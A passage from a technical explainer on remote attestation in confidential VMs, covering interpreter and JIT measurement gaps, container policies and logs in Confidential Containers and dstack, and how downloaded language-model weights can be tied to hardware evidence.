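The kernel can't apply any of this to an interpreter that doesn't ask. In August 2025, Salaün (2025), in a talk at Linux Security Summit Europe, still described changing the interpreters as a next step. As far as public documentation shows, few had changed by late 2026:

- **Bash and Java on openEuler.** openEuler's modified Bash checks shell scripts, and its build of BiSheng JDK 8 checks Java class and archive files. Both checks are off by default.
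- **Standard Python.** A developer asked for support in *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a thread on Python's forum. A reply considered it unlikely, because users would expect the check to be complete and the project didn't have the staff to promise that.
- **Node.js.** An open issue, *Script execution control on Linux* (l0kod), says Node.js would have to check every file that contains code and follow both securebits.
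- **Perl.** The developer who wrote to the Python forum knew of a request on GitHub but of no further progress.

An administrator turns on openEuler's checks with `exec_check.bash=1` and `exec_check.java=1` on the kernel command line, so a verifier that checks the measured command line can see that they were on. openEuler tells administrators to first give every existing shell script execute permission. The permission is then little evidence that a script is trustworthy, so openEuler combines the check with IMA appraisal. In its example, Bash refuses to run an executable script until the administrator imports a signed list containing the script's digest.

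The company that runs the summarising service could also build its own Python. Python's audit hooks let a customised interpreter run extra code before sensitive operations, and Python opens imported modules through the `io.open_code` function. Salaün suggests using that function to make the check for imports, and IMA can then log the check. The company would have to maintain this build, and the verifier would need to reject any list that included ordinary Python or another unmodified interpreter.

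Other security modules can use the same flag. *ipe: Add AT_EXECVE_CHECK support for script enforcement* (Huang, 2025) proposes using it in Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), which decides whether to allow a file based on properties such as the dm-verity volume it came from. Previously, IPE could check the interpreter but not its scripts. Here too, the interpreter would have to request the check and comply with the result.

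### Machine code that never had a file

Some runtimes turn a program into machine code while it is running. This is just-in-time (JIT) compilation, and Java and JavaScript rely on it for speed. A typical runtime starts by interpreting the program and counting how often it uses each function. For a function it uses often, the runtime then:

1. asks the kernel for anonymous memory, which has no file behind it
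2. translates the function and writes the machine code into that memory
3. asks the kernel to make the memory executable
4. jumps to the new code whenever the program calls the function.

IMA records nothing during these steps because its code for memory mappings and permission changes returns immediately if there is no file to hash.

A related gap exists for real files, because a program can map a file as data and later ask the kernel to make the mapping executable. IMA can't hash the file at that moment because of how the kernel orders its locks. If an appraisal rule covers the file, IMA refuses the change. Under a policy that only measures, the code runs and that step adds no entry to the measurement log.

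Hashing the JIT compiler's output would be possible but rarely useful. The output can depend on the processor's features, the data the program has handled, the order in which background threads finished, and memory addresses that Linux randomises at each start. A compiler that makes 20 independent yes-or-no optimisation choices can produce 2^20, or 1,048,576, versions of a program. The runtime may also discard code and recompile it as conditions change, so a hash would soon be out of date.

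It is more practical to measure the inputs:

`machine code = compiler(program, data so far, processor, settings)`

If the verifier has digests for the compiler and the program, it can conclude that the machine code should be one of the valid translations of that program, but it can't determine which one. The conclusion doesn't hold if the compiler has a bug that produces wrong code, or if someone has altered the runtime's memory.

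### eBPF programs inside the kernel

eBPF lets a program load small pieces of code into the Linux kernel, usually to filter network traffic, trace activity or enforce rules. A loader passes the instructions to the kernel from its own memory. The kernel checks that they are safe to run, then usually translates them into machine code with its own JIT compiler.

IMA can record the loader and, under a policy that covers reads, the file that held the eBPF code, but it has no standard entry for the instructions that reached the kernel. This gap matters more than it would for an ordinary script because some eBPF programs can read other programs' data or change how a kernel function responds. The kernel's safety check is meant to prevent crashes and invalid memory access, not to detect programs with an unacceptable purpose.

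The instructions are better to hash than the translated code because they vary less. They still vary somewhat, because loaders adjust them to the running kernel and insert temporary numbers that identify shared data. A hash for attestation would have to leave out those numbers or set them to a fixed value. The kernel would also have to compute the hash, since an administrator could otherwise use a different loader that records nothing.

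Linux 6.18 added support for signed eBPF programs, so a guest can accept only those from an approved publisher. A verifier would need evidence that the guest enforced this restriction. A company could instead build a kernel without eBPF loading, but would lose tracing tools and some of systemd's controls on network and device access.

### GPU kernels built while a model loads

In GPU programming, a kernel is a function that runs on the graphics processor, not the core of the operating system. AI frameworks often generate kernels at run time. PyTorch, for example, can generate source code for kernels suited to a particular model and compile it for the installed GPU. NVIDIA's driver can also compile an intermediate form of GPU code when a program doesn't include code already compiled for that GPU.

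The framework may build several versions of a GPU kernel, time them and keep the fastest, so two identical VMs can end up with different versions if one was briefly busier. Kernels can also differ with the input size, GPU model and compiler version.

IMA's rules for executable files don't cover GPU code. The main processor never executes this code, so the framework handles it as data and sends it to the GPU through the driver. The GPU's attestation doesn't list the kernels that programs load later. A wrong kernel could alter a summary or copy a client's text to another part of GPU memory even if the model file was correct.

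Compiling GPU kernels can take minutes, so frameworks cache the results. A cache entry's name is usually derived from the source code and settings, which helps the framework find the kernel but doesn't prove that the stored machine code came from that source. Anyone who can write to the cache can influence what the GPU runs after the next restart.

Meta's log for WhatsApp has a category for such caches. A digest can show that the VM loaded the cache Meta logged, but reviewers would still need to rebuild the cache or inspect its machine code to check whether it matches the framework's source.

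### Choosing what to measure or forbid

Measuring the compiler and source adds the least overhead, because the service runs at its normal speed and only has to protect files it already uses, but the verifier must trust a large compiler. For PyTorch, the measured set would include the framework, the GPU compiler, the driver, the settings and the model's code. Some model formats can contain code, which would belong in that set too.

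Compiling ahead of time gives the verifier exact machine code to approve. GraalVM Native Image does this for Java programs, and AOTInductor does it for PyTorch models. The company then needs a separate build for each type of GPU and loses optimisations based on live data. It also has to turn off the remaining JIT compilers, which could otherwise generate and run code the verifier hasn't approved. NVIDIA's driver has a setting that disables its JIT compiler.

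A measured cache is a compromise for software that doesn't support full compilation in advance. The company runs the model once on a trusted build machine, saves the compiled kernels and puts them on a dm-verity volume. At run time, the framework must stop if it needs a kernel that is missing from the volume. Otherwise an unusual document length could trigger a compilation that is not reported to the verifier. Many framework and driver updates also require rebuilding the cache.

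A rule that forbids anonymous executable memory prevents ordinary JIT compilation on the main processor. SELinux, a Linux security module, can deny such memory, and the research system PS-UIE also refuses it. Node.js can run without a JIT compiler, though more slowly, but the standard Java runtime wouldn't work because it generates even its interpreter in memory at startup. The rule doesn't affect scripts or GPU kernels. It also has to withstand an administrator inside the guest. Aleksa Sarai noted in the debate on Salaün's proposal that such a user has many ways to run code without an interpreter.

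A service that must accept code nobody can approve in advance can only confine the runtime. The Linux kernel's *Executability check* (2024) distinguishes a Python script on a server, which can use any system call, from JavaScript in a browser, which should already be in a sandbox. A separate process without network access or keys could run the unknown code on one client's document at a time. This would be somewhat slower and less convenient, and a flaw in the sandbox would remove the protection.

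| Choice | What the verifier may conclude if it has evidence for the whole setup |
|---|---|
| Measure compiler and source | The running code is a translation of approved source, provided the compiler worked correctly |
| Compile ahead of time | The VM loaded exactly the approved machine code |
| Measure the cache | The cached kernels are the approved ones, though they may not match their source |
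| Forbid anonymous executable memory | Machine code on the main processor came from files, which IMA can measure |
| Confine the runtime | The VM may have run unknown code, which could reach only what the sandbox allowed |

The summarising service could keep its Python scripts and GPU cache on a dm-verity volume, and use a framework that does not compile new kernels and a modified Python that follows both securebits. A client could then identify the service's approved scripts and GPU code from the launch digest. If the company later let clients upload their own scripts for converting documents, the launch digest would identify the sandbox that ran them but not the scripts.

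## How are containers pulled after boot tied to the evidence?

The text converter in the document-summarising service comes from a public registry, a server that stores container images. The VM downloads it after the boot software has finished its measurements. To connect the converter to a hardware report, the guest needs an exact identifier for the image and must get both that identifier and the container's runtime settings into a field that the processor signs.

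### What an image digest covers

A container image has three kinds of part. Layers are archives of files, which the guest stacks to build the container's file system. A configuration file gives the default command, environment variables and user account. The manifest is a short text that lists the digests of the configuration and of every layer. The image digest is the hash of the manifest:

`manifest = SHA-256(configuration), SHA-256(layer 1), SHA-256(layer 2), ...`

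`image digest = SHA-256(manifest)`

Changing one byte in any layer changes that layer's digest, which changes the manifest and so the image digest. A guest that has the expected image digest can therefore download the image from an untrusted registry. It hashes the manifest, compares the result with the expected digest, and checks each layer against the manifest.

People often request an image by a tag instead, such as `converter:latest` or `converter:2.4`. A tag is a label in the registry, and anyone with permission to publish there can usually move it to a different image. Suppose the company's settings file names `converter:latest`, and the guest records a hash of that file. If the publisher moves the tag, the VM will run a different program the next time it pulls the image, but the hash of the settings file will stay the same. Writing `converter@sha256:` followed by the digest prevents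 this.

### What else determines how a container behaves

How somebody starts and controls a container can greatly change what it does without changing the image digest. Whoever starts the converter can replace its default command, set environment variables, and mount outside folders over files in the image. Once it is running, an administrator may be able to execute further commands inside it or send data to its standard input.

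Kubernetes makes the settings harder to predict. It starts containers in groups called pods and changes the pod description that a user submits, for example by adding environment variables. Even an honest cluster may therefore start the converter with settings its owner never wrote, and a verifier that accepts only one exact hash of all the settings would reject the converter.

*Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, a talk by Kulke (2025), compares three ways to account for containers pulled after boot. The cluster's owner could restrict Kubernetes to predictable operations, but its interface is huge and still growing. The guest could log every request it receives, much as IMA logs files. Or the guest could enforce a policy that defines which requests it accepts, with fixed values for some settings, such as the image digest, and patterns for others. Confidential Containers,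 an open-source project described in the talk, uses a policy, while dstack, another open-source system, relies mainly on a log.

### Confidential Containers: fixing the workload in advance

Confidential Containers builds on Kata Containers, which runs each pod in its own VM. The Kata runtime, a program on the host, sends requests to the Kata agent, a program in the VM, to pull an image, create a container or run a command. In a confidential VM, the customer doesn't trust the host, so the agent checks each request against a policy.

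Edgeless Systems sells a product called Contrast that works this way. According to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, a deployment goes through these steps:

1. On a trusted computer, the workload's owner runs a tool that reads the Kubernetes files. The tool notes each image's digest and works out the permitted commands, arguments and environment variables.
2. The tool writes these into a policy, puts the policy in a configuration document called init-data, and attaches the document to the pod's description.
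3. The Kata runtime on the host hashes the document and launches the VM with that hash in a field of the hardware report. The field is HOST_DATA on SEV-SNP and MRCONFIGID on TDX.
4. Inside the VM, a small program hashes the document it has received and compares the result with the field. If they match, it gives the policy to the Kata agent.
5. The agent checks every later request against the policy. It pulls an image only if the requested digest is the one in the policy.
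6. The pod sends a hardware report to the owner's coordinator, which issues a certificate only if the hash is on its list of permitted documents.

The init-data document can also hold settings for other guest programs. A sample from Confidential Containers includes settings for the attestation agent and the component that handles secrets, and it specifies the hash algorithm. HOST_DATA holds 32 bytes, the length of a SHA-256 hash, and MRCONFIGID holds 48, the length of a SHA-384 hash. According to an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker, whoever computes the reference value should use the algorithm specified in the document.

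The untrusted host fills in HOST_DATA, but it can't substitute a different policy undetected. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that AMD's secure processor doesn't interpret the field. The processor accepts the value when the hypervisor completes the launch and later copies it into the report. If the host supplies the approved hash with a different policy, the program in step 4 finds the mismatch. If it supplies a different policy with that policy's own hash, the report shows an unapproved hash. The host can't change the field once the VM is running.

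### The verifier's three comparisons

Imamura breaks the verifier's work into three comparisons. For the converter they would be:

| What the verifier compares | With what | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Launch digest | Reference value for the guest image | The VM started with the expected container software and policy checker |
| HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID | Hash of the expected policy | The guest received that policy |
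| Image digest written in the policy | Reference value for the converter | The policy permits the expected converter |

All three are necessary. Without the first, the VM might contain an agent that ignores its policy. Without the second, the right agent might be following someone else's policy. Without the third, the verifier would know the policy's hash, but the policy might permit any image. On a TDX machine whose MRTD covers only the firmware, the first comparison also has to include the RTMRs that identify the kernel and container software.

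Skipping the second comparison is especially risky because guest images are generic. The Confidential Containers project warns that two workloads with different container images can have the same launch measurements by default. If both can request hardware reports, one customer's workload could produce a report that passes for another's. The project advises making the measured init-data different, for instance by including the public key of the customer's own key service.

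### What a policy can leave open

A policy that Contrast generates fixes the command, its arguments and the image's contents. It also rejects extra environment variables, additional commands inside the container and data sent to standard input. Edgeless Systems lists three blind spots as well:

- The host can start the containers in any order, or leave some out.
- The host can omit environment variables that were present when the owner generated the policy.
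- Mounted volumes have no integrity check, apart from the container's own root volume. This matters most for settings and secrets that Kubernetes supplies as files.

If the converter reads its output address from a mounted settings file, the host could change that address even when the policy and image digest are correct. The company could prevent this by putting the file inside the image or having the converter check the file's signature. The policy can also expose passwords, because the tool may copy them into it as environment variables, and anyone allowed to read the pod's description can read the policy.

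A policy may also permit far more than its owner realises. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells administrators not to use the default agent policy in production because it is permissive. At a minimum, they must disable the request that runs commands in a container, because a cluster administrator could use it to read sensitive data. A verifier could correctly confirm the hash of this permissive policy even though the policy lets the VM accept almost anything.

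The policies are also stateless. The agent evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones, so a policy can't require a firewall container to start before the converter. In early 2025, Kulke reported work on stateful policies, but also that policies can exceed the size Kubernetes allows and that most people who have to write them are unfamiliar with Rego, the policy language.

### dstack: recording the workload as it arrives

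Phala's dstack runs Docker containers in a TDX guest. The developer describes the application in a file named `app-compose.json`. This file contains the names of permitted environment variables, a Docker Compose file that lists the containers and their settings, and optionally a script to run before the containers start. The host puts `app-compose.json` in a shared folder, and the guest copies it at boot.

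zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) describes what happens next. The guest's setup program extends RTMR[3] with a fixed series of events:

| Event | What the guest records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `system-preparing` | An empty value | Marks the start of setup |
| `app-id` | A 20-byte identifier | Names the application across updates |
| `compose-hash` | SHA-256 of `app-compose.json` | Identifies the current configuration |
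| `instance-id` | A 20-byte identifier | Names this particular VM, unless the developer turns it off |
| `boot-mr-done` | An empty value | Marks the end of the measurements that precede key release |
| `system-ready` | An empty value | Shows that the guest has its keys and has mounted its encrypted disk |

Between the last two events, the guest requests its keys from a key management service (KMS). Docker starts only after `system-ready`. Containers can add their own events through a program called the guest agent.

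The application ID and the compose hash are easy to confuse. By default, the ID is the first 20 bytes of the hash of the original `app-compose.json`, and it stays the same when the developer updates the file, while `compose-hash` changes with each edit. A client that checked only `app-id` would therefore accept every later version of the application.

A client receives the quote and the event log in the application's TLS certificate. The client checks the certificate and Intel's signature, replays the log, and confirms that the report data matches the certificate's public key. MRTD and RTMR[0] to RTMR[2] identify the operating system, including the root hash of its dm-verity volume. A tool called `dstack-mr` can compute their expected values on a computer without TDX. The client still has to compare `compose-hash` with a configuration it has read.

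### What the dstack audit found

Two zkSecurity consultants examined parts of dstack between 26 May and 13 June 2025. They reported 14 findings, of which one was high severity, seven medium, four low and two informational. Several involve data that never reached RTMR[3], and others involve verification software that ignored part of the evidence.

The most direct gap was that RTMR[3] held the hash of the configuration file but not the digests of the images Docker pulled. If the file named an image by tag, someone with access to the registry could replace the image, and the VM would present the same `compose-hash` after its next boot. zkSecurity considered it ideal to measure the image digests themselves, and recommended that dstack meanwhile refuse any image without a fixed digest. Phala agreed to make fixed digests a requirement for production in its documentation and examples. Developers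 can ignore a documented requirement, so a client should check the configuration file for the digests.

Two other files from the shared folder were missing from the record. One holds system settings, such as the addresses of the key service and the container registry, and the other holds the application's own settings. The auditors recommended measuring both, but Phala instead documented why it considered this unnecessary. An unmeasured registry address does little harm if the configuration fixes every image digest, because the guest would reject the wrong image. Application settings don't have this protection, so an application that uses them has to check them itself.

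The developer encrypts the values of environment variables so that the host can't read them, but encryption with a public key doesn't prove who wrote a value. Anyone with access to the host could obtain the key and substitute different values. The configuration file limits the damage because it lists the permitted names and `compose-hash` covers that list. In the WhatsApp audit, by contrast, the names were unrestricted. Phala expanded its security guide and planned a launch token and built-in authentication for the values.

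dstack's configuration file can include a script that runs with full administrator rights before the containers start. The guest recorded this script as part of `compose-hash`, but the auditors found that the KMS in dstack's standard test setup returned the application's original keys whatever the hash was. A host could therefore have changed the script, and the altered VM would still have received the keys. The auditors wanted the default setup to require a rule about acceptable hashes. Phala responded by extending the documentation.

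The library that verified quotes also omitted some checks. It tested only one debugging bit, but Intel's instructions require the whole byte to be zero. The other bits in that byte were not yet in use. The library also didn't check Intel's lists of revoked certificates. Phala fixed both problems.

The high-severity finding was that Phala had built the virtual firmware in a configuration designed for guests that trust their hypervisor. The hardware measured this firmware correctly in MRTD, so a client comparing that measurement with Phala's published build would still have found a match. Phala switched to the configuration that treats the hypervisor as hostile.

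### A correct enforcer or a complete log

With Confidential Containers, the hardware report shows what the policy allowed at launch. It is the same whether the VM has started one permitted container, all of them or none. If a bug in the Kata agent let the host start a forbidden container, the report would not change, so the verifier could not notice. The design therefore depends on the agent checking every kind of request correctly. Kulke points out that Kata also has users who don't need confidentiality, so its developers may change or add a request without considering the effect on existing policies.

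dstack's log depends less on refusing things. If the guest records a harmful configuration, the evidence shows it, and a client can decline to connect. The guest has to record everything that matters, though, and somebody has to examine the entries before trusting the VM. The missing image digests broke the first condition, and the test KMS broke the second.

Neither system is purely one kind. The dstack guest drops environment variables that the configuration doesn't permit. It also checks MRCONFIGID at boot, and setup fails if the field is nonzero and doesn't match `compose-hash`. A customer who sets MRCONFIGID gets a configuration that is fixed at launch and also recorded in RTMR[3].

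The two systems differ in everyday use:

| Task | Confidential Containers | dstack |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the converter | New policy, new hash, new VM | New `compose-hash` at the next boot, same `app-id` |
| Running several containers | One policy lists them all, but the host can omit some | One hash covers the whole list, with no automatic entry for each container |
| Releasing a secret | The key service checks the launch digest and the policy hash | The key service checks the registers and the events in the log |

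Both systems require a restart for an update, because the host-set field is fixed at launch and dstack reads its configuration only at boot. Both also require someone to remove the old hash from the approved list, or the host can keep starting the old converter.

dstack's stable application ID makes it easy to keep data across updates. The KMS can give an approved new version the same disk key as the old one. With Confidential Containers, the customer arranges this in the key service. Confidential Containers' *Policies* distinguishes the agent policy inside the VM from two others that belong to Trustee, the project's verifier and key service. An attestation policy sets out how Trustee evaluates the hardware evidence, and a resource policy determines which workload receives which secret. Even a strict agent policy gives little protection if the resource policy releases the secret to any genuine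 confidential VM.

A dstack guest requests its keys before Docker pulls any images. The KMS therefore could not check the image digests in the log, even if the guest recorded each one on arrival, so the configuration file has to list them in advance. If another container starts later, clients could learn of it from a new log entry, but the VM would already have its keys.

Kulke gave three reasons for preferring a policy to a log in Confidential Containers. Some processors have no runtime registers, some requests contain values that the owner can't predict, and a log would be hard for a verifier to judge. But he doubted that a policy is enough for very long-running workloads, such as AI training or a language model that serves users for months. For these workloads, repeated measurement could detect changes after launch.

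### Separate evidence for each customer

A Kubernetes cluster can also run several customers' containers in one confidential VM. IMA keeps a single list for the whole guest, so a customer who verified the list would see the names and digests of everyone else's files. Galanou and colleagues built a system that gives each customer evidence about only their own workload.

The system has three main parts, all on a read-only dm-verity volume whose root hash the launch digest covers. A policy enforcer applies each customer's rules and uses eBPF programs in the kernel to control file access. A recorder hashes container images, deployment files and any other files the customer specifies, and logs the enforcer's actions. A reporter collects the entries for one workload and signs them. The reporter creates its key when the VM boots and includes the public half in a hardware report, so the customer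 can trace the signature back to AMD.

To check the converter, a customer would send its workload identifier and a nonce. In the SEV-SNP prototype, a request covering 12 small files, the workload's policy and its log entries took about 12 milliseconds, including 5.3 for the hardware report. Checking the root volume of about 2.6 gigabytes added 2.6 seconds to each boot.

The researchers also used the system to record software builds, and measured how much IMA slowed builds on the same machine. IMA slowed a single Linux kernel build by about 5%, and 64 simultaneous builds by 62%. Their own eBPF recorder added a negligible delay, but it recorded only which source repositories and versions a build requested through the `git` program, while IMA hashed the files that the build used. The comparison therefore doesn't show that eBPF could collect the same evidence with less delay.

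Customers of this system have to trust the shared guest kernel and the enforcer. The design doesn't address a host that restores an older saved state or runs two copies of the same state. Galanou and colleagues built it only for SEV-SNP, though they expect the approach to work on TDX and Arm. They left databases, machine learning and long-running tests to future work.

### Giving each container its own protection

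Both Confidential Containers and dstack put a container engine inside the VM, and the customer has to trust that engine. *Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the container engine on the host instead, and each container holds its own small protected environment for the sensitive program. On TDX and AMD hardware, Docker starts a container, and QEMU starts a confidential VM inside it.

For TDX, the guest computes

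`report data = SHA-256(application's public key || nonce || image hash)`

The processor signs this value, so one quote links a fresh connection to an image hash. But the guest supplies that hash, so the verifier also has to check that the measured guest software computes the hash from the image it actually loads.

Lu and colleagues built versions of their system for Intel SGX, TDX and AMD SEV, and compared the TDX and SEV versions with Confidential Containers. On TDX, their system was faster at system calls, starting processes and switching between them, and about as fast at floating-point arithmetic. On SEV, the two systems performed similarly. On SGX, reading and writing files was substantially slower than in a program written directly for SGX, because the data passes through extra layers.

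The paper describes Arca's trusted software as little more than the application. This is more accurate for SGX than for the TDX and AMD versions, which still need firmware, a kernel and an initial RAM disk in every VM. The AMD tests ran on an EPYC 7401, which predates SEV-SNP, so the results don't cover SEV-SNP. The planned next steps are formal verification and making different kinds of protected environment work together.

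*NACRE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further: it does without the VM and has the hardware protect the container itself. The design is for RISC-V, an open processor architecture. The host's Linux kernel still schedules the container's processes and allocates their memory, but modified hardware stops it from reading that memory. A small monitor with higher privileges approves changes to protected memory. A verifier would receive one measurement covering the monitor's configuration, the application image and the container's policy, and would have no guest operating system to evaluate.

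The researchers tested the design in QEMU, which emulated the new processor features. On five basic tests of system calls and communication between processes, the protected container's average results were within 3.5% of an ordinary container's, and a web server's throughput was 1.9% lower. Since no such processor exists yet, these figures mainly show that the software path works. In a heavier test with 2,000 workers, the protected container took 4.6 times as long in total.

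The prototype isn't yet secure against a malicious host, because it relies on the host's kernel to cooperate in registering and scheduling protected processes. It also assumes the container image is trusted and has no code to produce an attestation report, so a client can't yet use it to find out which container is running.

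## How can model files downloaded at run time be measured?

The document-summarising service also downloads a language model after boot. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The programs in the VM read them as data, but the weights determine what the service writes. If someone replaced them, the summaries could change completely while every program in the VM kept its approved digest.

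Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in confidential VMs, describes how a provider can advertise a model but serve a quantised version under the same name. Quantisation stores each number in the model in fewer bits, which saves memory but may give worse answers.

Weights usually arrive after boot because they are large. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Providers also prefer to use one VM image for many models rather than rebuild the image for each one.

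### A model is a folder of files

The weights are only part of what the service downloads:

| File | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Produce different text from the same document |
| Adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task | Change the output while the main weights stay the same |
| Tokenizer, which converts text into numbers | Make the model read different words |
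| Configuration | Shorten the text the model can take in, or change how randomly it picks words |
| Chat template, which wraps text around each request | Add instructions that the user never sees |
| Bundled code | Run as a program inside the VM |

Adapters are easy to miss when measuring model files. According to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), services can manage public base models and specialised adapters as separate assets. Two customers' services could then report the same digest for the base model but behave quite differently because they use different adapters.

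As with a container image, a manifest of digests gives the whole folder one identifier:

`manifest = (name 1, SHA-256(file 1)), (name 2, SHA-256(file 2)), ...`

`model digest = SHA-256(manifest)`

The manifest should include file names because the server uses them to determine each file's purpose. WhatsApp's original digest left them out. The loader should also reject any file that isn't listed, since some frameworks automatically load extra files from the folder.

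### Formats that can run code

Some model formats can contain programs, as the pickle files at WhatsApp could. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions a pickle attack that swaps a model's weights as the model loads, and malicious custom operations in ONNX, another model format. In the pickle attack, the weights in memory could differ from those in the file even if the guest recorded the file's digest correctly. A reviewer would have to examine the code in the file as well as the weights.

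Safetensors, the format Meta moved to, holds only tensors, which are grids of numbers. The file begins with a header that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. A bug in the loader could still let a malformed file do harm.

A model folder can contain unsafe code even when the weights are in a safe format. The model's publisher can include Python files that define its structure, and some frameworks will run them if the operator allows it. Chat templates are small programs too, though frameworks usually limit what they can do. A verifier has to treat both like the service's other scripts.

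### Four ways to check 140 GB

Each of these methods answers a different need, and a service can combine them:

| Method | When the check happens | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the whole file | Once, before the service starts answering | The loader read a file with this digest | Whether a later read returned the same bytes |
| Hash tree | On each read from the disk | The volume returned only the approved bytes | Whether the server loaded its model from that volume |
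| Signed manifest | Once, usually after the download | The publisher approved these files | Whether they are the current version, and whether they changed later |
| Release a decryption key | Once, when the VM requests the key | Only a VM that met the owner's conditions received the key | Which weights the VM went on to load |

Hashing everything is simple but slow. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, timed it in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Hashing the 15 GB Llama-3.1-8B model took about 27 seconds, or 0.55 GB per second, and two smaller models went slightly slower. At that rate the larger model would need

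`140 GB / 0.55 GB per second = about 255 seconds`

or a little over four minutes. A machine that could hash 2 GB per second would need 70 seconds. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise puts a 100 GB model at several minutes on an ordinary processor.

The delay matters less if the service hashes the model once and keeps it loaded. In the tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, hashing took 27 of the 43 seconds needed to answer and attest a single prompt with the Llama model. In a session of 50 prompts, it took 28 of 256 seconds.

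Meta's loader copies the file into protected memory before hashing it, so the host can't change it afterwards, but here the copy needs 140 GB of memory. A loader could instead hash each piece in memory and send that same piece to the GPU, but it would have to hold back all requests until the final digest matched.

Chantasantitam and colleagues use another method for training data too large to keep in memory. They hash each record, together with its position, as the program reads it, and multiply the results:

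`D = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × ... mod p`

where `p` is a large prime. The product is the same whatever order the program reads in, and including the position exposes a host that swaps records. Each record takes roughly 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. The method could also cover weights that stay on disk, though it only records what the program read and doesn't block a wrong record.

A hash tree does block wrong data. With dm-verity's usual 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte digests, the tree for the 140 GB model has four levels of hashes:

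| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | 267,029 |
| 2 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 |

The hashes take up 1.1 GB. Whoever builds the volume must read it all once to make the hash tree, but the VM can use the volume immediately and check blocks as it reads them. Tinfoil found that these checks made loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer when nothing was in the cache. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed.

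A signature provides evidence of who approved the files, which neither kind of hash does. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, presents model signing as a way to establish trust between a model's producers and its users. The guest still has to hash the files to check them against the signed manifest, so signing saves no time. An older model with a known fault also keeps its valid signature.

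Key release mainly protects the model's owner. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design in which the owner distributes encrypted weights and sets conditions for releasing the key. A key service gives the key only to a VM whose evidence meets those conditions, so the platform's operator can store the files but cannot read them. NVIDIA lists several dangers that remain, including a malicious VM image from the model's provider, flawed software in the VM and an application that logs its users' data.

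A client can't identify the model from the release of a key alone, because the same key might decrypt several versions. The host could also have damaged the file, unless the encryption detects changes. The client therefore also needs a digest of the model in the VM's evidence.

### What the GPU's evidence covers

GPU attestation covers the device and the software that operates it, but not the model weights. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes the driver and VBIOS (the GPU's startup firmware) versions, and whether the GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values. Google Cloud says that attesting the GPU verifies the VBIOS, and recommends Secure Boot to ensure that the driver is NVIDIA's.

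Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes the checks and measurements used in a commercial service. The GPU checks cover whether the hardware is genuine, as well as the firmware, driver and debug mode. On TDX machines, RTMR[3] holds measurements specific to the workload, such as the software that runs the model. The page lists no separate digest for the weights, so a customer who wanted to identify the model would have to find out whether another measurement covers them.

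The GPU's evidence is still necessary, because without it the guest might send the weights and the clients' documents to a device that the host can read. The weights travel to the attested GPU over an encrypted connection that the driver sets up. A verifier can therefore trace them from a measured file, through measured software in the guest, to a genuine GPU. The GPU's evidence would be the same even if the guest's software altered the weights on the way.

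### A deployment that ties weights to the launch digest

Meta's WhatsApp system checks each model against a public log before its main service starts. Tinfoil's tool, Modelwrap, instead puts the model's identity into the evidence from launch. According to Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* and the company's account of Modelwrap, a release works like this:

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. It checks the files, packs them into a read-only disk image and builds a dm-verity tree.
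2. The developer puts the tree's root hash in a configuration file, which also lists the container images and the command that starts the model server.
3. An automated build calculates the measurements that the finished VM should have, signs them and enters them in a public transparency log.
4. The VM starts with the SHA-256 hash of the configuration file on its kernel command line, which the hardware evidence covers.
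5. A program in the measured image compares the configuration file with that hash. It then mounts the weights through dm-verity and checks the GPU's evidence, and it stops the boot if the GPU fails.
6. The model server loads the weights, and the kernel checks each block as it comes from the disk.
7. The client's software verifies the hardware report, compares the measurements with the published ones, and confirms that its connection ends inside the verified VM.

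The evidence therefore forms a chain:

`hardware report → command line → configuration file → root hash → every block of the weights`

The configuration file also determines whether the server uses the right volume, because the server's command points to a folder named after the root hash.

A sample in Tinfoil's *Model weights* pins Google's Gemma 4 31B to one Hugging Face version and one root hash. Anyone can run Modelwrap on that version and compare the result with the pinned hash. The root hash depends on the disk layout as well as the weights, so Modelwrap has to arrange the files identically every time. Tinfoil numbers each set of layout rules and never changes a set after releasing it.

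Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) also avoids the problem that Trail of Bits found in LUKS2, where the guest accepted settings from an unmeasured disk header. Modelwrap ignores the dm-verity header on the disk, takes the data size from the configuration file, and derives the other settings from the model's name and version.

Customers of Tinfoil's shared service verify a router, which runs in its own confidential VM and checks the VMs that hold the models. The router's measured code ties each model name to a software repository, but the router accepts the latest release from that repository. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights under the same model name, and the router would accept it. The public log would show the change, and customers can ask the router which release it has verified, but the change would go unnoticed unless someone checked.

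### When the model is secret

For a public model, a client can download the weights and compute the reference value. If a company keeps its weights secret, an outsider can use the digest only to check that the weights haven't changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats a secret model's name as an alias for particular weights, and suggests having a measured program check that the name always maps to the same hash.

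Modelwrap supports this case with an encrypted disk image. The encryption itself doesn't detect changes, but the encrypted data includes a dm-verity tree, which the guest uses to detect them after decrypting. The owner can withhold the key until the VM has passed attestation, and clients can still check whether the root hash has changed.

Clients may want to know more about a model than its digest. Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that a model running in protected hardware can still leak sensitive inputs through its answers. Testing the model might reveal this fault, which its digest can't show.

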